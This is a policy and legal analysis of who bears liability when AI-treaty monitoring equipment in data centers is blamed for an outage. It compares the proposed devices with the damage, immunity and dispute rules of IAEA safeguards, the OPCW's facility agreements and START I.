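# Liability, compensation and attribution when treaty monitoring equipment is blamed for a data center outage

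## Monitoring equipment in data centers and how it could be blamed for an outage

A treaty limiting the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would need a way to check that its parties comply. Much of that checking would take place in data centers, which house the specialized chips, or accelerators, that companies use to train and run large AI models. Researchers have proposed fitting these sites with monitoring equipment, such as sensors, seals, cameras, meters and network taps, to help show whether the use of the chips complies with the treaty. An inspectorate, either an international body or a foreign state, would install the equipment and read its data. Some of the equipment would sit on the power and network connections of a working commercial site. If that site then has an outage, meaning an unplanned loss of power, cooling, network or computing in all or part of the data center,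 its operator or government may blame the equipment.

As of December 2026, no known AI agreement in force provides for monitoring equipment in data centers. In September, the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The channel was still not operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). The accord in that headline concerns theft, smuggling and attacks on infrastructure, and VOA mentions no inspection of data centers. Later in November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC (The Straits Times,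 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with that understanding (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

### What the proposals would install

Treaty monitoring equipment for data centers has so far only been proposed in research papers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, five include tamper-proof cameras, four include devices outside the chip that check what it is doing, and four include kill-switches. Monitoring could be widespread under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would forbid anyone to keep more computing power than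 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators provide (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

Cameras and seals interfere least with a site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, suggests using cameras to show whether anyone has moved or tampered with the chips or the other monitoring equipment, and notes that data centers already use security cameras. Tamper-evident packaging acts as a seal by showing whether someone has opened a device.

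Baker and colleagues propose putting electricity meters on the power distribution units that feed the servers, to count the hours that chips are active and compare them with the work the operator has declared. More precise readings might require a device between each chip and its power supply, which would mean altering the server's design. The type of meter matters in a later dispute because a meter wired into the circuit carries the current and can interrupt it, while one that clamps around a cable senses the current from outside.

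A network tap copies data that passes between chips, servers or racks. It would have to keep only a sample, since Baker and colleagues estimate that a full recording would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds at most. Tapping the links between individual chips would mean replacing or modifying some of the most advanced hardware in the data center. Server-level taps are easier to build, though they too may require changes to network cards or switches.

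In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose routing all traffic entering or leaving a data center through a gateway. The gateway holds each packet briefly, rewrites parts of its header that could hide a message, and releases it on a fixed schedule. It also sends the inspectorate a hash, a short fingerprint of the data. The scheme works only if the site has no other connection to the outside world, so a gateway that fails would cut off everything behind it. Cankaya and colleagues expect an operator to spread the task over many gateways, which would limit the damage from any one failure. Nobody has yet demonstrated the design in hardware. A software simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, compared with 100 gigabits per second for a typical link at the edge of a data center, though they argue that existing commercial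 components can reach that speed.

Other devices would control the chips as well as monitor them. Baker and colleagues discuss chips that slow themselves down unless they regularly receive a digital confirmation of compliance. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a secure processor beside the accelerator that could control which other chips the accelerator connects to, perhaps inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Such devices can stop a data center's work even when they function as designed. With such an enclosure, a false tamper alarm would permanently destroy an expensive chip.

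Monitoring equipment mostly interacts with the cooling system indirectly. Temperature sensors only take readings, but a sealed enclosure around a server could obstruct the flow of air or coolant. No treaty has yet put this equipment into service, so the effects in the table are inferences from where each device would sit.

| Equipment | What it touches | Likely effect if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Camera or seal | Nothing the chips depend on | Work continues; the monitoring record has a gap |
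| Clamp-on power meter | The outside of a power cable | Work continues |
| Meter or other device wired into the supply | Power | The servers or chips behind it lose power |
| Network tap in the data path | Network | Errors on the link, or loss of the link |
| Gateway for all outside traffic | Network | Customers lose access; computing inside may go on |
| Compliance lock or tamper-proof enclosure | The chips, and possibly cooling | Chips slow down, overheat or suffer permanent damage |

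*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but cites a judgment that the highest level of audit, which includes continuous monitoring, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". An investigator would therefore have no record of how often continuous monitoring devices fail in ordinary service.

### Routes to failure

A defect may lie in one unit or in the design. If all treaty parties use the same device designs, as Baker and colleagues suggest, comparing sites would help show which, because a design flaw would be present in every monitored data center, while a faulty unit would affect only one. They also estimate that tight measurement might need a sensor or tap for every accelerator, which means millions of devices worldwide. Using one sensor per server rack would require far fewer devices, but estimates of how much computing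 took place would have larger errors. An inspectorate that wants precision is therefore exposed to more claims, because it has more devices that can break.

Faulty installation can damage a site even when every device works properly. Installers have to open electrical cabinets and unplug cables in a working data center. A terminal left loose may heat up for weeks before it fails. An optical splitter, a passive part that diverts some of the light in a fiber to a tap, may leave the link's signal too weak to be reliable.

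Software faults in monitoring equipment could also disrupt a data center. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues describe keeps tables that match each rewritten connection to the original, and an update that corrupted those tables would break connections across the site. An error in licensing software could slow thousands of chips at once. Baker and colleagues would often keep monitoring devices off the internet, partly as a safeguard against sabotage, so that an inspectorate cannot send a message to many of them at once. That isolation would also prevent the inspectorate from quickly sending out a repair after a bad update.

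Interference by a third party is the hardest of these routes to rule out. A state outside the treaty, a criminal group or a disgruntled employee might tamper with a device to damage the site or the treaty. The inspectorate may also be a suspect because, as Baker and colleagues warn, taps and sensors could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. They propose letting the host oversee manufacture, scan the devices and take a random sample apart. A host that had examined and accepted a device would find it harder to argue in a later claim that it contained such functions.

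Some losses could be deliberate. An operator might fake hardware failures to pass hidden signals out of a site, and Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the gateway could inject "pseudo-failures" to mask those signals. If an inspectorate adopted that measure, its equipment would interrupt some of the operator's work on purpose, so the treaty would need to set in advance how much interruption the operator must tolerate.

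### Two rival explanations

Large clusters of accelerators fail often, even without monitoring equipment. Cankaya and colleagues cite figures from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model, in which 16,384 accelerators suffered 419 interruptions in 54 days, or roughly one per 50,000 chip-hours. Most such interruptions are far smaller than a site-wide outage, but they show how many ordinary failures an investigator would have to rule out before blaming a new meter.

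The other possibility is that the host staged the outage. It might want a reason to remove the equipment, compensation, or a period in which the meters record nothing. Governments do make accusations that inspectors cannot easily disprove, as Iran did about nuclear inspectors' cameras. Cankaya and colleagues observe that the operator controls when connections break and when hardware "fails", and they propose looking for suspicious failure rates. That test is suited to detecting many small faked failures but would do little to detect a single large one.

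### Who is involved, and what they stand to gain

The company or agency that runs the data center (the operator) is the first to bear the loss from an outage. It can claim compensation from another party if the monitoring equipment is found to be at fault, but if the finding is that its own wiring failed, it has to cover the loss itself and answer questions from its customers.

The state hosting the data center has mixed interests. Blaming the equipment gives it grounds to demand looser monitoring, and if a state agency operates the data center, the state may also receive the compensation. But the same type of device may be its only way to monitor a rival's data centers, and discrediting the device at home would weaken that monitoring.

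A finding against the inspectorate's equipment threatens its budget and its access to other sites. A finding that the outage was staged would clear the inspectorate but oblige it to accuse a treaty party of bad faith. Its independence will depend on who runs it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Scher and colleagues would give special weight to the separate verification efforts of the United States and China. Under that arrangement, a suspect meter could belong to the host's main rival.

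The manufacturer would rather the cause be an installer's mistake than a product defect, especially if it has sold the same product for use at hundreds of sites. The other treaty parties want monitoring to continue, and probably pay part of the inspectorate's costs. But they also have identical devices in their own data centers, so they need to know about any real defect.

### Cause, responsibility and the duty to pay

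A causal finding is a conclusion about what physically caused the outage, such as a short circuit inside a meter that tripped a breaker. Attribution is a conclusion about which person, company, state or organization is answerable for that cause. The manufacturer, the contractor who fitted the meter, or an operator who ignored a warning light might be responsible for the short circuit. In the gateway described by Cankaya and colleagues, the inspectorate controls the processor that computes the hashes and the host controls a component that re-times them, so a finding that the gateway failed does not establish whose part failed.

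Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a loss. The fault standard determines how badly a party must have behaved before it owes anything. Under strict liability, causing the damage is enough. Other standards require negligence (a lack of reasonable care), gross negligence or intent. Immunity protects an international organization, a state or their staff from being sued in national courts. An inspectorate can be both liable and immune, in which case it owes the operator compensation but the operator cannot sue for it in a national court. Nuclear, chemical and missile agreements have dealt with these questions in several ways.

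The technical proposals for AI include almost nothing on liability or compensation. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, leaving out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on verification and set aside enforcement and other parts of an agreement. Cankaya and colleagues consider an operator that fakes failures, but propose no terms for a failure of the gateway itself or for a claim against its owner. Baker and colleagues discuss sabotage through taps and sensors, but their remedies are technical precautions, with no terms for compensation if those precautions fail. This finding does not extend to the treaty articles that Scher and colleagues drafted.

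### An invented example

A made-up case helps show what a claim would involve. A data center with 20,000 accelerators had 6 outages in the 24 months before the inspectorate installed a treaty power meter and a network sensor, a baseline of one every four months. It had 4 in the 6 months after installation. The last one stopped work for nine hours, and the site also lost an hour of finished computation that it had not yet saved. The operator blames the new equipment, and the inspectorate denies that the equipment was the cause.

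The count covers only outages that affected all or a large part of the site, because a party that could choose which smaller failures to count as outages could produce almost any trend it wanted. At the failure rate from Meta's figures, 20,000 accelerators would have about ten of these smaller hardware failures a day.

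## What IAEA and chemical weapons agreements say about damage

Two international bodies already have the right to place monitoring equipment inside industrial sites. The IAEA uses cameras, seals and other instruments at nuclear facilities, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can install instruments at sites that make or destroy toxic chemicals. The agreements governing both systems allow claims for damage but contain very little about how to decide them. OPCW member states also did not follow advice from the organization's staff to limit what it could owe.

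### The IAEA's standard agreement

A country that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state accepts IAEA safeguards, which are checks that its nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA bases each country's agreement on a standard text, INFCIRC/153.

Paragraph 4 requires the agency to design its safeguards to avoid "undue interference" in a state's peaceful nuclear activities, especially the operation of facilities, and to fit the management practices needed for safe and economic operation. "Undue" allows some interference, such as a short planned shutdown to install a camera. Because the duty concerns how the agency designs its safeguards, the failure of one camera would probably not breach it. An operator would have a stronger case if the agency kept installing a type of camera that it knew failed repeatedly.

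Under paragraph 15, each side pays its own costs if the state is a member of the IAEA. The agency reimburses extraordinary expenses that result from a specific request it made, provided it agreed to do so in advance. It also pays for any additional measuring or sampling that its inspectors request. Under a similar rule, a data center operator could recover the cost of a planned shutdown to install a meter if the inspectorate agreed beforehand to pay. The rule would not cover an unplanned outage, because the inspectorate would not have agreed in advance to reimburse it.

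Paragraph 16 covers third-party claims for nuclear damage, such as those from a plant's neighbors. If a state's laws protect its own nationals against these claims, for example through insurance, the state must give the agency and its officials the same protection. No source proposes a similar rule for an AI treaty, but one could require the host state to extend to the inspectorate any protection that its data center operators have against customers' claims.

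Paragraph 17 covers other damage. A claim by either the state or the agency against the other for damage that results from the implementation of safeguards "shall be settled in accordance with international law". The paragraph would apply if a camera mount short-circuited a control panel, or if the plant's staff wrecked an IAEA camera.

Paragraphs 20 to 22 cover disagreements about what the agreement means or how it applies. Either side can require consultations, and the state can ask the IAEA's Board of Governors to consider the question and can take part in the discussion. If negotiation fails, either side can take the dispute to a tribunal of three arbitrators. Each side names one, and those two choose a chairman. If a side names nobody within 30 days, or the two arbitrators cannot agree on a chairman within 30 days, either side may ask the President of the International Court of Justice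 to make the appointment. A decision needs the support of two arbitrators and is binding.

A state cannot ask the tribunal to review a Board finding that the agency is unable to verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. It could therefore arbitrate over whether a camera damaged its plant, but not over a Board finding that the loss of the camera's pictures had made verification impossible. The Board can also demand urgent action from the state during a dispute.

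Paragraph 17 does not mention the tribunal, so to reach it, a claim for damage would have to qualify as a dispute about how the agreement applies. The state would have a good argument that it does, because paragraph 17 is part of the agreement. The agency might reply that the cause of a short circuit is an engineering question, not one of interpreting or applying a treaty.

### What paragraph 17 leaves open

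Countries could have filled in the details in their own agreements, but East Germany did not, judging by the text in its law gazette, the Gesetzblatt (1972). Article 17 repeats the standard wording on damage almost exactly, and Article 22 does the same for arbitration.

The wording sets no fault standard. A state could argue that the agency must pay for any damage its equipment causes, and the agency could answer that it owes nothing unless it was careless. *Certain Issues Relating to the Draft Models for Facility Agreements* (1998), a note by the OPCW's Director-General, offers some evidence of the IAEA's own view. It quotes Paul Szasz, who wrote a book on the IAEA's law and practice. According to Szasz, the agency had always assumed that it would be liable to anyone injured "by its fault" or by the fault of staff on duty. This suggests that the agency expected to pay for negligence but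 not for blameless accidents, though such an assumption does not bind a tribunal.

There is also no list of the losses that count. Paragraph 17 refers to "any damage", which clearly covers a burnt-out server. It is less clear whether it covers a day's lost revenue, a penalty owed to a customer or a training run that has to start again. These losses would make up most of the cost of most data center outages.

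INFCIRC/153 sets no cap on compensation and no deadline for claiming it. The missing deadline could be a particular problem in disputes about equipment, because a state could wait five years and then make its claim during a political quarrel, after engineers had replaced the wiring and thrown away the meter. An AI treaty could prevent this by requiring notice of a claim within weeks of the outage, while the equipment can still be examined. That requirement would also go beyond INFCIRC/153.

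The operator has no right to bring a claim itself. Paragraph 17 covers claims between the parties to the agreement, which are the state and the IAEA. A private company would have to persuade its government to act for it. The government might refuse, or drop the claim in return for a concession on something else, and paragraph 17 does not require it to pass on any money it receives. It could also pursue a claim that the company thought groundless.

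### Rules for inspectors and instruments at chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires its parties to destroy any they have. The OPCW's staff, the Technical Secretariat, carries out inspections under the convention. Most of the rules for these inspections are in the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, or Verification Annex.

Paragraph 40 of Part II requires inspectors to avoid "unnecessarily hampering or delaying" a facility's operation and to avoid affecting its safety. The safety duty is stricter because it has no exception for necessary interference. If a treaty meter cut power to some servers, the operator could complain only that the interruption was unnecessary, but it could rely on the safety duty if the same fault disabled the fire alarms.

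Paragraph 40 also forbids inspectors to operate the facility. If they need equipment run, they must ask the site's representative to arrange it. Some devices proposed for data centers, such as compliance locks on chips or gateways for the site's outside traffic, would be hard to reconcile with this rule because they do part of the operator's job. An AI treaty modeled on paragraph 40 would need an exception for these devices, and the inspectorate could then no longer answer every claim by pointing out that the operator had sole control of the site.

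The Secretariat keeps custody of inspectors' equipment and must calibrate it, approve it and protect it from unauthorized alteration. The inspected state can check at the border that each item matches its approved description and refuse any that does not. When listing approved equipment, the Secretariat must take full account of safety at every type of facility where inspectors are likely to use it. A claimant could cite these duties if a device proved unsuitable for the site, because they make the device's condition largely the Secretariat's responsibility.

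Part III of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex allows the Secretariat to install continuous monitoring instruments and seals on site where the Convention and the site's agreement provide for them. The state must help prepare for and support them. It may inspect any instrument the inspectors use or install, and may have it tested in front of its own representatives. After an outage, a host state could use this right to insist on a test of the suspect meter, following procedures both sides had agreed.

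The state must tell the Secretariat immediately about any event that affects or might affect the monitoring system. If the system shows an anomaly, the Secretariat must find out at once whether its equipment malfunctioned or something happened at the facility, visiting the site if necessary. Both rules exist to protect the monitoring. Part III does not require anyone to investigate whether the monitoring equipment harmed the facility, and it has no clause on damage. But investigating such harm would involve much the same work, so an AI treaty could use one procedure for both.

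### Who does the installing

Each site has its own facility agreement, which the OPCW and the state negotiate from a template. The OPCW's *Model Facility Agreement for Chemical Weapons Destruction Facilities* (2000) is the template closest to a plan for a monitored data center, because it provides for instruments and inspectors to be present continuously at an operating plant. The OPCW must request logistical support at least 30 days before it plans to install continuous monitoring equipment. The state supplies the electricity and prepares the site.

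Inspectors who later find they need more or different equipment can have it fitted during a stoppage if the state agrees and the work does not delay the restart. The state's own staff install it while the inspectors watch, and the inspectors can test it. During planned shutdowns, if the inspectors ask, the state also maintains and calibrates any inspection equipment that is integral to the destruction process. An attachment to the agreement covers stopping the plant to install and test equipment.

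If an AI treaty followed this practice, the operator's electrician would connect the treaty meter, so a loose terminal would usually be the operator's mistake. The inspectorate would still be responsible for a defect inside the meter or for wrong instructions. This arrangement would protect the inspectorate from claims about poor workmanship, but it would also let a host that wanted an outage connect the meter badly on purpose. The inspectors would therefore need to record what they saw and the results of their test.

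The template also allows the state to decline an inspection activity that it thinks would endanger the facility, its personnel or the inspectors. The state must explain why and offer another way of getting the same result, and the inspectors record the refusal in their report. A data center operator with this right could object to a risky connection before installation. An operator that did not object would find it harder to argue afterwards that the danger was obvious.

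OPCW's *Model Facility Agreement for Chemical Weapons Production Facilities* (1999) also requires the state to keep a log-book of every activity at the facility, including any broken seal and the reason for it. In an emergency the state may break a seal, but it must notify the OPCW as soon as it can. These facilities are closed and awaiting destruction or conversion to peaceful use. A working data center could not log every activity, but it could log all work on or near the monitoring equipment. An operator with a similar emergency right could cut a seal to reach a burning cabinet without violating the treaty.

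### Who the facility agreements leave out

The Convention has no general rule on liability, so the only clauses on damage to a site are in the facility agreements. *Facility agreements under the chemical weapons convention inspections*, a paper from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, describes these agreements as, in effect, inspection contracts. It emphasizes that the OPCW negotiates them with the state, and that the Convention does not guarantee the plant's owner or operator any say in their terms. This causes no difficulty at a government plant, where the government negotiates for itself, but at a private plant someone else settles the terms on which the company could recover a loss. The paper adds that for some categories of plant the state can choose whether to have an agreement. If a plant without one were damaged, there would be no liability clause to apply.

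In its templates, the US government tries to involve the company, but this changes little about damage claims. Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Schedule 2 Model Facility Agreement*, the plant's representative can object to unsafe photography and must acknowledge the release of documents in writing, but the clause on damage covers only claims between the US government and the OPCW.

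### The dispute over limits in 1998

By November 1998 the OPCW's Executive Council had approved a number of facility agreements. Under all of them except the first three transitional arrangements, the OPCW and the inspected state were liable to each other only for gross negligence or intentional wrongdoing.

The Council had also approved two draft templates for future agreements, one for facilities that handle Schedule 1 chemicals, which have few peaceful uses, and one for plants that handle Schedule 2 chemicals, which industry uses more widely. Neither draft limited liability. Claims for damage or injury from inspections would be settled "in accordance with international law" and, where appropriate, under Article XIV of the Convention, which covers disputes. The drafts then went to the Conference of the States Parties, the meeting of all member states, for adoption.

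The Director-General's note appeared on 19 November, the day before the Conference was due to end. It advised member states to consider adding a limit, so that neither the OPCW nor an inspected state would have to accept claims for simple negligence.

An international organization is a legal person, so a claimant can pursue the organization itself instead of its members. The Director-General wrote that the extent of its liability was "far from clearly defined", but that organizations had accepted the principle of liability. The OPCW had already accepted responsibility toward its own staff, including for accidents and illness in service. The liability clauses in the facility agreements did not rule liability out, so a reader could take them as acknowledging that on-site inspections might create it.

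The Director-General saw two problems with leaving the templates unchanged. First, states with older agreements could claim only for gross negligence or intent, while states with newer ones could claim for more, and this unequal treatment "would seem inadmissible as a matter of principle". Second, the OPCW could probably not cover compensation in a serious case from its budget or through insurance. The Secretariat therefore considered it a duty to limit liability wherever it could, until the member states instructed it otherwise.

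The Conference did not follow the advice, and the following day it adopted OPCW's *Model Facility Agreement for Schedule 1 Facilities* (1998) with the unlimited clause intact. The templates for production facilities and destruction facilities, adopted in 1999 and 2000, have the same clause.

| Text | Date | Liability between the OPCW and the state |
|---|---|---|
| Facility agreements already approved, with three exceptions | Before 19 November 1998 | Gross negligence or intent only |
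| Draft Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 templates | September and October 1998 | No stated limit |
| Adopted Schedule 1 template | 20 November 1998 | No stated limit |
| Adopted production facility template | 29 June 1999 | No stated limit |
| Adopted destruction facility template | 19 May 2000 | No stated limit |

Delegates had at most a day to consider the note, which might explain the first decision but not those of 1999 and 2000. The note had also recommended changing how states comment on inspectors' preliminary findings, using wording from existing agreements. Both later templates include that wording but not the liability limit from the existing agreements. The documents give no reasons, but this at least suggests that states were willing to keep the limit out. An individual agreement could still differ from its template.

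The absence of a limit does not amount to strict liability. As with the IAEA's paragraph 17, the fault standard would have to come from international law. The choice of standard matters most for ordinary mistakes, such as a badly fitted connector or a faulty software update, which are also the mistakes an inspectorate is most likely to make in a data center. A gross negligence rule would leave the operator to bear the losses from nearly all of them, which might give the host state a real grievance to use against the monitoring.

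The Director-General's worry about money would be more serious for AI. At the H100 price given by Scher and colleagues, the accelerators in the invented data center would cost roughly $625 million to replace. If a design flaw in tamper-proof enclosures destroyed a tenth of them, the inspectorate would face a claim for more than $60 million.

Negotiators can agree on automatic payment when a loss is small and predictable. Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Schedule 1 Model Facility Agreement*, the United States can require inspectors to leave contaminated protective equipment behind, but must then reimburse the OPCW without anyone having to prove fault. Although no source proposes it, an AI treaty could treat predictable losses the same way, such as a blown fuse or an agreed hour of downtime, and keep formal claims for larger disputes.

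### Immunity alongside liability

The Director-General wrote in the 1998 note that the OPCW's immunity would in most cases protect it from the effects of liability, but added that lawyers normally treat immunity and responsibility as separate issues. If an operator sued the OPCW in its own country, the court would therefore probably dismiss the case on grounds of immunity before considering what caused the damage. The operator's government could still bring a claim under the facility agreement, which may be why the Director-General remained concerned about the budget.

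The IAEA's position is similar. Paragraph 10 of INFCIRC/153 requires states that have joined a separate agreement on the agency's privileges and immunities to apply it. Other states must grant enough immunity for the agency and its staff to do their work effectively. A tribunal under paragraph 22 could still decide a claim despite the agency's immunity in national courts, because the agency accepts the tribunal's authority when it signs the safeguards agreement.

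OPCW inspectors have the same immunity from legal proceedings as diplomats. Immunity for their official acts continues after they leave the country. The Director-General can waive an inspector's immunity when it would obstruct justice and a waiver would not harm the Convention's implementation, but must do so expressly. An operator could not avoid the organization's immunity by suing the inspector who fitted the meter.

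The approved equipment that inspectors carry is also inviolable, subject to the Convention's other rules, so police or a local court could not simply seize it as evidence. It is less clear whether this protection covers a meter that inspectors have installed and left behind. A host state would be safer using its right to inspect and test the meter than seizing it. The meter's manufacturer would not normally share the inspectorate's immunity, so an operator might do better to sue the manufacturer if the fault was a product defect.

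### Leaks and outages

The OPCW's members did exclude liability for one kind of harm. Under paragraph 22 of the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, the organization "shall not be held liable" if its staff breach confidentiality. The Director-General must investigate alleged breaches and discipline staff who violated their obligations. In serious cases, the Director-General can also waive their immunity. A special commission considers breaches that involve both a state and the organization. The liability clauses in the facility agreement templates leave this exclusion in place.

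For a data center, the exclusion could matter more than the rules on physical damage. A network tap might interrupt a link for an hour, or an inspector might use it to copy an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, which may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. Under the OPCW's rules, the state could claim for the interruption but not for the theft. An operator that suffered both would have a reason to attribute as much of its loss as possible to the outage, so an investigator would have to separate the two losses.

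Under INFCIRC/153, by contrast, the IAEA must take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and the paragraphs on claims contain no exclusion for leaks. A state could argue that a leak is damage resulting from safeguards and claim for it under paragraph 17.

### How often claims arise

In 1998 the Director-General called the question of remedies "largely theoretical" because there were few precedents for liability claims against international organizations, other than claims by their own staff. The remark concerns international organizations in general and does not show whether anyone, before or since, has claimed against the IAEA or the OPCW for damage caused by a camera, seal or other instrument.

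Even if such claims have been rare, they could be common under an AI treaty. Cameras and seals are mostly separate from the process they monitor, whereas some of the proposed data center devices would carry the site's power or traffic. Ownership may also matter, because a government may see little point in a formal claim when its own plant loses a day's work, while a private operator with angry customers has good reason to make one.

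### The invented outage under both sets of rules

In the invented case, 20,000 accelerators stop for nine hours and each loses an hour of work. The total is 200,000 accelerator-hours, of which 180,000 are idle time and 20,000 are work that the operator must repeat.

Under rules like those of INFCIRC/153, the operator would first ask its government to take up the case. The government would consult the inspectorate and could raise the matter with the inspectorate's governing board, where other treaty parties with the same meters would hear it. If that failed, the government could request arbitration. An uncooperative opponent could delay the tribunal by 30 days at each of two stages, plus the time taken to make appointments. The tribunal would then have to choose a fault standard, decide whether idle time counts as damage, and set its own procedure for hearing engineers. Paragraph 17 does not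 settle whether the rise in outages, from one every four months to one every six weeks, would be enough to show that the meter was to blame.

Under the chemical weapons rules, the host state would have to report the outage immediately if it might have affected the monitoring equipment. The state could then have the meter tested in front of its representatives, but the operator would have no comparable right. In the US templates, inspectors can have a chemical sample split into at least four parts, one of which may stay with the plant. A burnt-out meter cannot be split, so the operator would depend on its government's access to the test.

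The table compares the two kinds of OPCW clause. The comparison is an interpretation of the texts, since no tribunal is known to have applied the clauses to a case like this.

| Cause of the outage | If only gross negligence or intent counts | If international law decides |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden defect in the meter that careful testing would have missed | No compensation | Uncertain, because the fault standard is open |
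| A terminal that the inspectorate's installer left loose | Probably no compensation | The state has a reasonable claim |
| A type of meter that the inspectorate kept using despite repeated warnings | The state has a reasonable claim | The state has a strong claim |
| Sabotage by the inspectorate's staff on its orders | Compensation due | Compensation due |
| A meter that the operator's electrician connected wrongly | No compensation | Probably no compensation, and the inspectorate may claim for its meter |

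The OPCW clause might defeat the claim before anyone considered fault, because it covers damage "resulting from inspections at the facility" and the meter could have failed when no inspector was there. This would probably not matter at a chemical weapons destruction facility, where the template treats the inspection as continuous once it has begun. At a Schedule 1 facility, inspections are separate events, and the template has a different section for visits to service monitoring systems. The OPCW could argue that damage from an instrument that failed between inspections did not result from an inspection. INFCIRC/153 is safer for the claimant because its clause covers the implementation of safeguards as a whole. A treaty that relied on unattended equipment could remove the doubt by expressly covering damage from that equipment's installation, operation or failure, whether or not an inspector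 was present.

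## What state-to-state arms control treaties say about damage and disputed equipment

Under the arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, each government sent its own people and instruments to the other's military sites. An AI treaty might work the same way, with the United States and China installing meters in each other's data centers. The missile treaties have detailed rules on who pays for monitoring equipment, who examines it and what happens if the host distrusts it, but very little on what happens if it damages something.

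### Permanent monitoring at missile plants

The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in July 1991 to limit their long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty let each side run a permanent monitoring system at plants where the other assembled certain missiles, to help count the missiles each plant produced. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, a US commentary, the United States could monitor plants at Votkinsk in Russia and Pavlograd in Ukraine, and the Soviet Union could monitor one at Promontory, Utah.

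Section XVI of the US State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* contains most of the rules. The host fenced the plant and used one gate, the portal, for anything leaving that was large enough to hold a missile. The inspecting country set up its equipment at the exits and in a strip outside the fence. Its staff, called monitors, could enter that strip at any time, as long as they first told one of the host's escorts.

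A failed camera at the gate might delay a truck but could not stop the assembly line. START I's negotiators therefore had less potential damage to plan for than negotiators would if a treaty required a meter wired into a data center's power supply.

Section XVI divides the costs in some detail.

| Item | Who paid |
|---|---|
| Electricity, water, fuel, building materials and site preparation for the monitoring system | Inspecting country |
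| Storage building, temporary shelters and lighting | Inspecting country |
| Direct telephone lines from the monitors to their embassy | Host |
| An ordinary telephone line, and use of the satellite link | Inspecting country |
| Moving the equipment because the host changed the plant's boundary | Host |
| Agreed rebuilding or demolition of the host's structures | Inspecting country |

In most cases, the side whose decision created a cost had to pay it. Under the same approach, an inspectorate would pay for the electricity its meters use, and an operator that rewired a hall would pay to move the meters. START I also required the two sides to plan any relocation of monitoring equipment so that monitoring could continue during the work.

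Paragraph 32, on rebuilding and demolition, is the only rule in Section XVI that mentions compensation. The inspecting country could do nothing to the host's structures without consent. If the two sides agreed to rebuild or demolish something, the inspecting country had to provide "the necessary compensation". This covers planned work, such as knocking down a wall to make room for a camera, but not an accident. The paragraph does not specify whether "necessary" compensation includes lost production as well as the cost of the wall.

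The host supplied the utility connections and dug the cable trenches at the inspecting country's expense. The host's own workers therefore did some of the work most likely to cause damage, as under the chemical weapons rules.

### Checks before installation

Before installation began, the leader of the monitoring team had to give the escorts the equipment's drawings and manuals and discuss them. The team also had to hand over operating and maintenance manuals before using them, along with any later changes. In a data center, this would let the operator's engineers check a meter's electrical rating against its intended circuit and read the documentation for a software update before anyone installed it. Section XVI does not settle who bears the loss if the engineers overlook an obvious fault.

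The inspecting country could also survey the site to learn about the ground and the available supplies. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* lists the surveyors' instruments, which on the Soviet side included a digital multimeter and an oscillograph, a device that records electrical signals. A similar survey of a data center could record the state of its wiring and power supply before the treaty equipment arrived. That record would help if the operator later blamed a meter for an older fault.

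The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 7 to the Inspection Protocol* contains the rules for shipping equipment. At least ten days before a cargo plane arrived, the inspecting country's embassy gave the host an inventory. The inventory had to describe each container's contents well enough for the host to match every item to the treaty's equipment lists. The host could examine the cargo where it entered the country, at an airport near the plant or at the plant. An escort and a member of the monitoring team then signed a joint inventory of what had arrived.

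Until both sides signed, the cargo stayed in storage that neither could enter alone. If the host examined it away from the plant, both sides sealed it for the rest of the journey. On arrival, they checked the seals together, and the monitors opened the containers in front of an escort.

These steps would help with a claim of sabotage. If investigators found a hidden defect in a meter, the signed inventory and two intact seals would make it unlikely that a third party had altered the meter between the examination and its arrival at the site. They would not rule out tampering at the factory or after installation. The inventory check also would not catch a fault such as a badly soldered joint, because the meter would still match its description.

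Once the equipment was in place, the host could not interfere with it or restrict the monitors' access to it. Escorts could watch the monitors install, test, operate and maintain it. The inspecting country could not block the host's access to its own buildings and security systems. A data center operator would need a similar guarantee, because its engineers might have to quickly reach a breaker behind a treaty meter.

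### Immunity and monthly reports

Monitors had much the same diplomatic immunity as OPCW inspectors, so the host could not arrest or sue a monitor who short-circuited a control panel. Only the monitor's own government could waive that immunity. If a monitor broke the monitoring rules, the host could have the monitor recalled.

If the host suspected an abuse of immunity, the two governments had to consult. If they determined that an abuse had occurred, the inspecting country had to prevent a repetition. Neither remedy involved money. According to the US commentary, these provisions are almost identical to those of the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned the two countries' ground-launched missiles of shorter and intermediate range.

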